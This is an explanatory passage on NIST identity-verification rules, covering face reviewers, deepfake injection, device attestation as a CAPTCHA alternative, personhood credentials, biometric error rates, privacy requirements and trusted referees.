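NIST requires providers to train and assess staff who compare faces, and to reassess them every year. The training must cover relatives, twins and people who look alike. NIST sets error limits for matching software but none for these reviewers, so a provider can meet the rules without knowing whether its staff do better than its software. Attackers can also inject fake video into a call with a reviewer, so staff must learn to spot delays and uneven skin tone, and must ask for unpredictable movements. Delays and uneven skin tone may become less useful signs as deepfakes improve.

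### Signed proofs instead of puzzles

A website can replace a CAPTCHA's puzzle with a signature from the visitor's device. In a typical design, the site sends a random number, the device signs it with a secret key, and the site checks the signature against a key that the device's maker vouches for. The number is new each time, so an attacker can't reuse a recorded answer. NIST calls signed information of this kind an attestation, and it can describe the device's maker, condition and sensors. Adversarial perturbations don't work against this check because no classifier examines the visitor's answer.

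The signature shows that a genuine device answered, but not who or what was using it. A bot operator can buy phones or rent other people's. If a site allowed two new accounts per device, creating 10,000 accounts would take 5,000 devices, which would be expensive but possible. To enforce that limit, the site or someone it trusts must recognise returning devices, which could also let them track the owners.

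The issuer of a personhood proof checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one, then gives them a credential to show to websites. With suitable cryptography, the holder can show the credential without revealing their name. But if the issuer uses a biometric search to find duplicates, an applicant could get a second proof by altering their face so that it doesn't match their earlier record.

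The search can also flag honest applicants as duplicates. At NIST's limit of one false alarm in 1,000 searches, an issuer with ten million applicants could wrongly flag 10,000 of them. NIST forbids providers from rejecting an applicant based on such a search without manual review, so staff would have to examine every flagged case. The classifier can still be fooled under this arrangement, but it checks each person once, under supervision, instead of at every visit to every website.

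Neither kind of proof keeps out an AI agent whose owner lets it use their phone or credential. A site that accepts some agents can still use the proof to hold someone responsible, but the proof does not suit a site that wants only human readers.

### Costs for genuine users

A site that required attestation from a trusted device would turn away people with old phones, or with phones whose software they had modified for legitimate reasons, and device makers would in effect decide who may enter. If a maker's signing key leaked, every site that relied on it would be exposed at once. NIST recommends attestation within federal agencies' own systems but leaves it optional for services to the public. Experts cited by Biometric Update think signed evidence from the camera is unlikely to become compulsory soon, because many consumer cameras lack such protection.

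Biometric checks also collect data that people cannot change after a leak. NIST requires providers to obtain explicit consent when they use biometrics to open an account, and to publish how long they keep the data and how they delete it. At login, the system must erase the sample after use. Comparing faces on the phone avoids storing face data centrally, but the operator then depends on the phone's maker to do the comparison properly.

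At NIST's limit of one false non-match in 100, a service with a million genuine applicants could reject 10,000 of them on the first try. Logins must always offer an alternative without biometrics. For people who can't complete the usual identity check, NIST recommends trusted referees, who are trained staff who can weigh other evidence. It lists disabled and older people, people without a home and victims of identity theft among those who may need a referee.

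Attackers can use these alternatives too. An impostor who cannot fool the matcher may claim it doesn't work for them and try to persuade a referee instead, or bribe one. NIST therefore requires controls against staff collusion, and requires that a referee who helps someone after a failed fraud check receive a summary of what failed.
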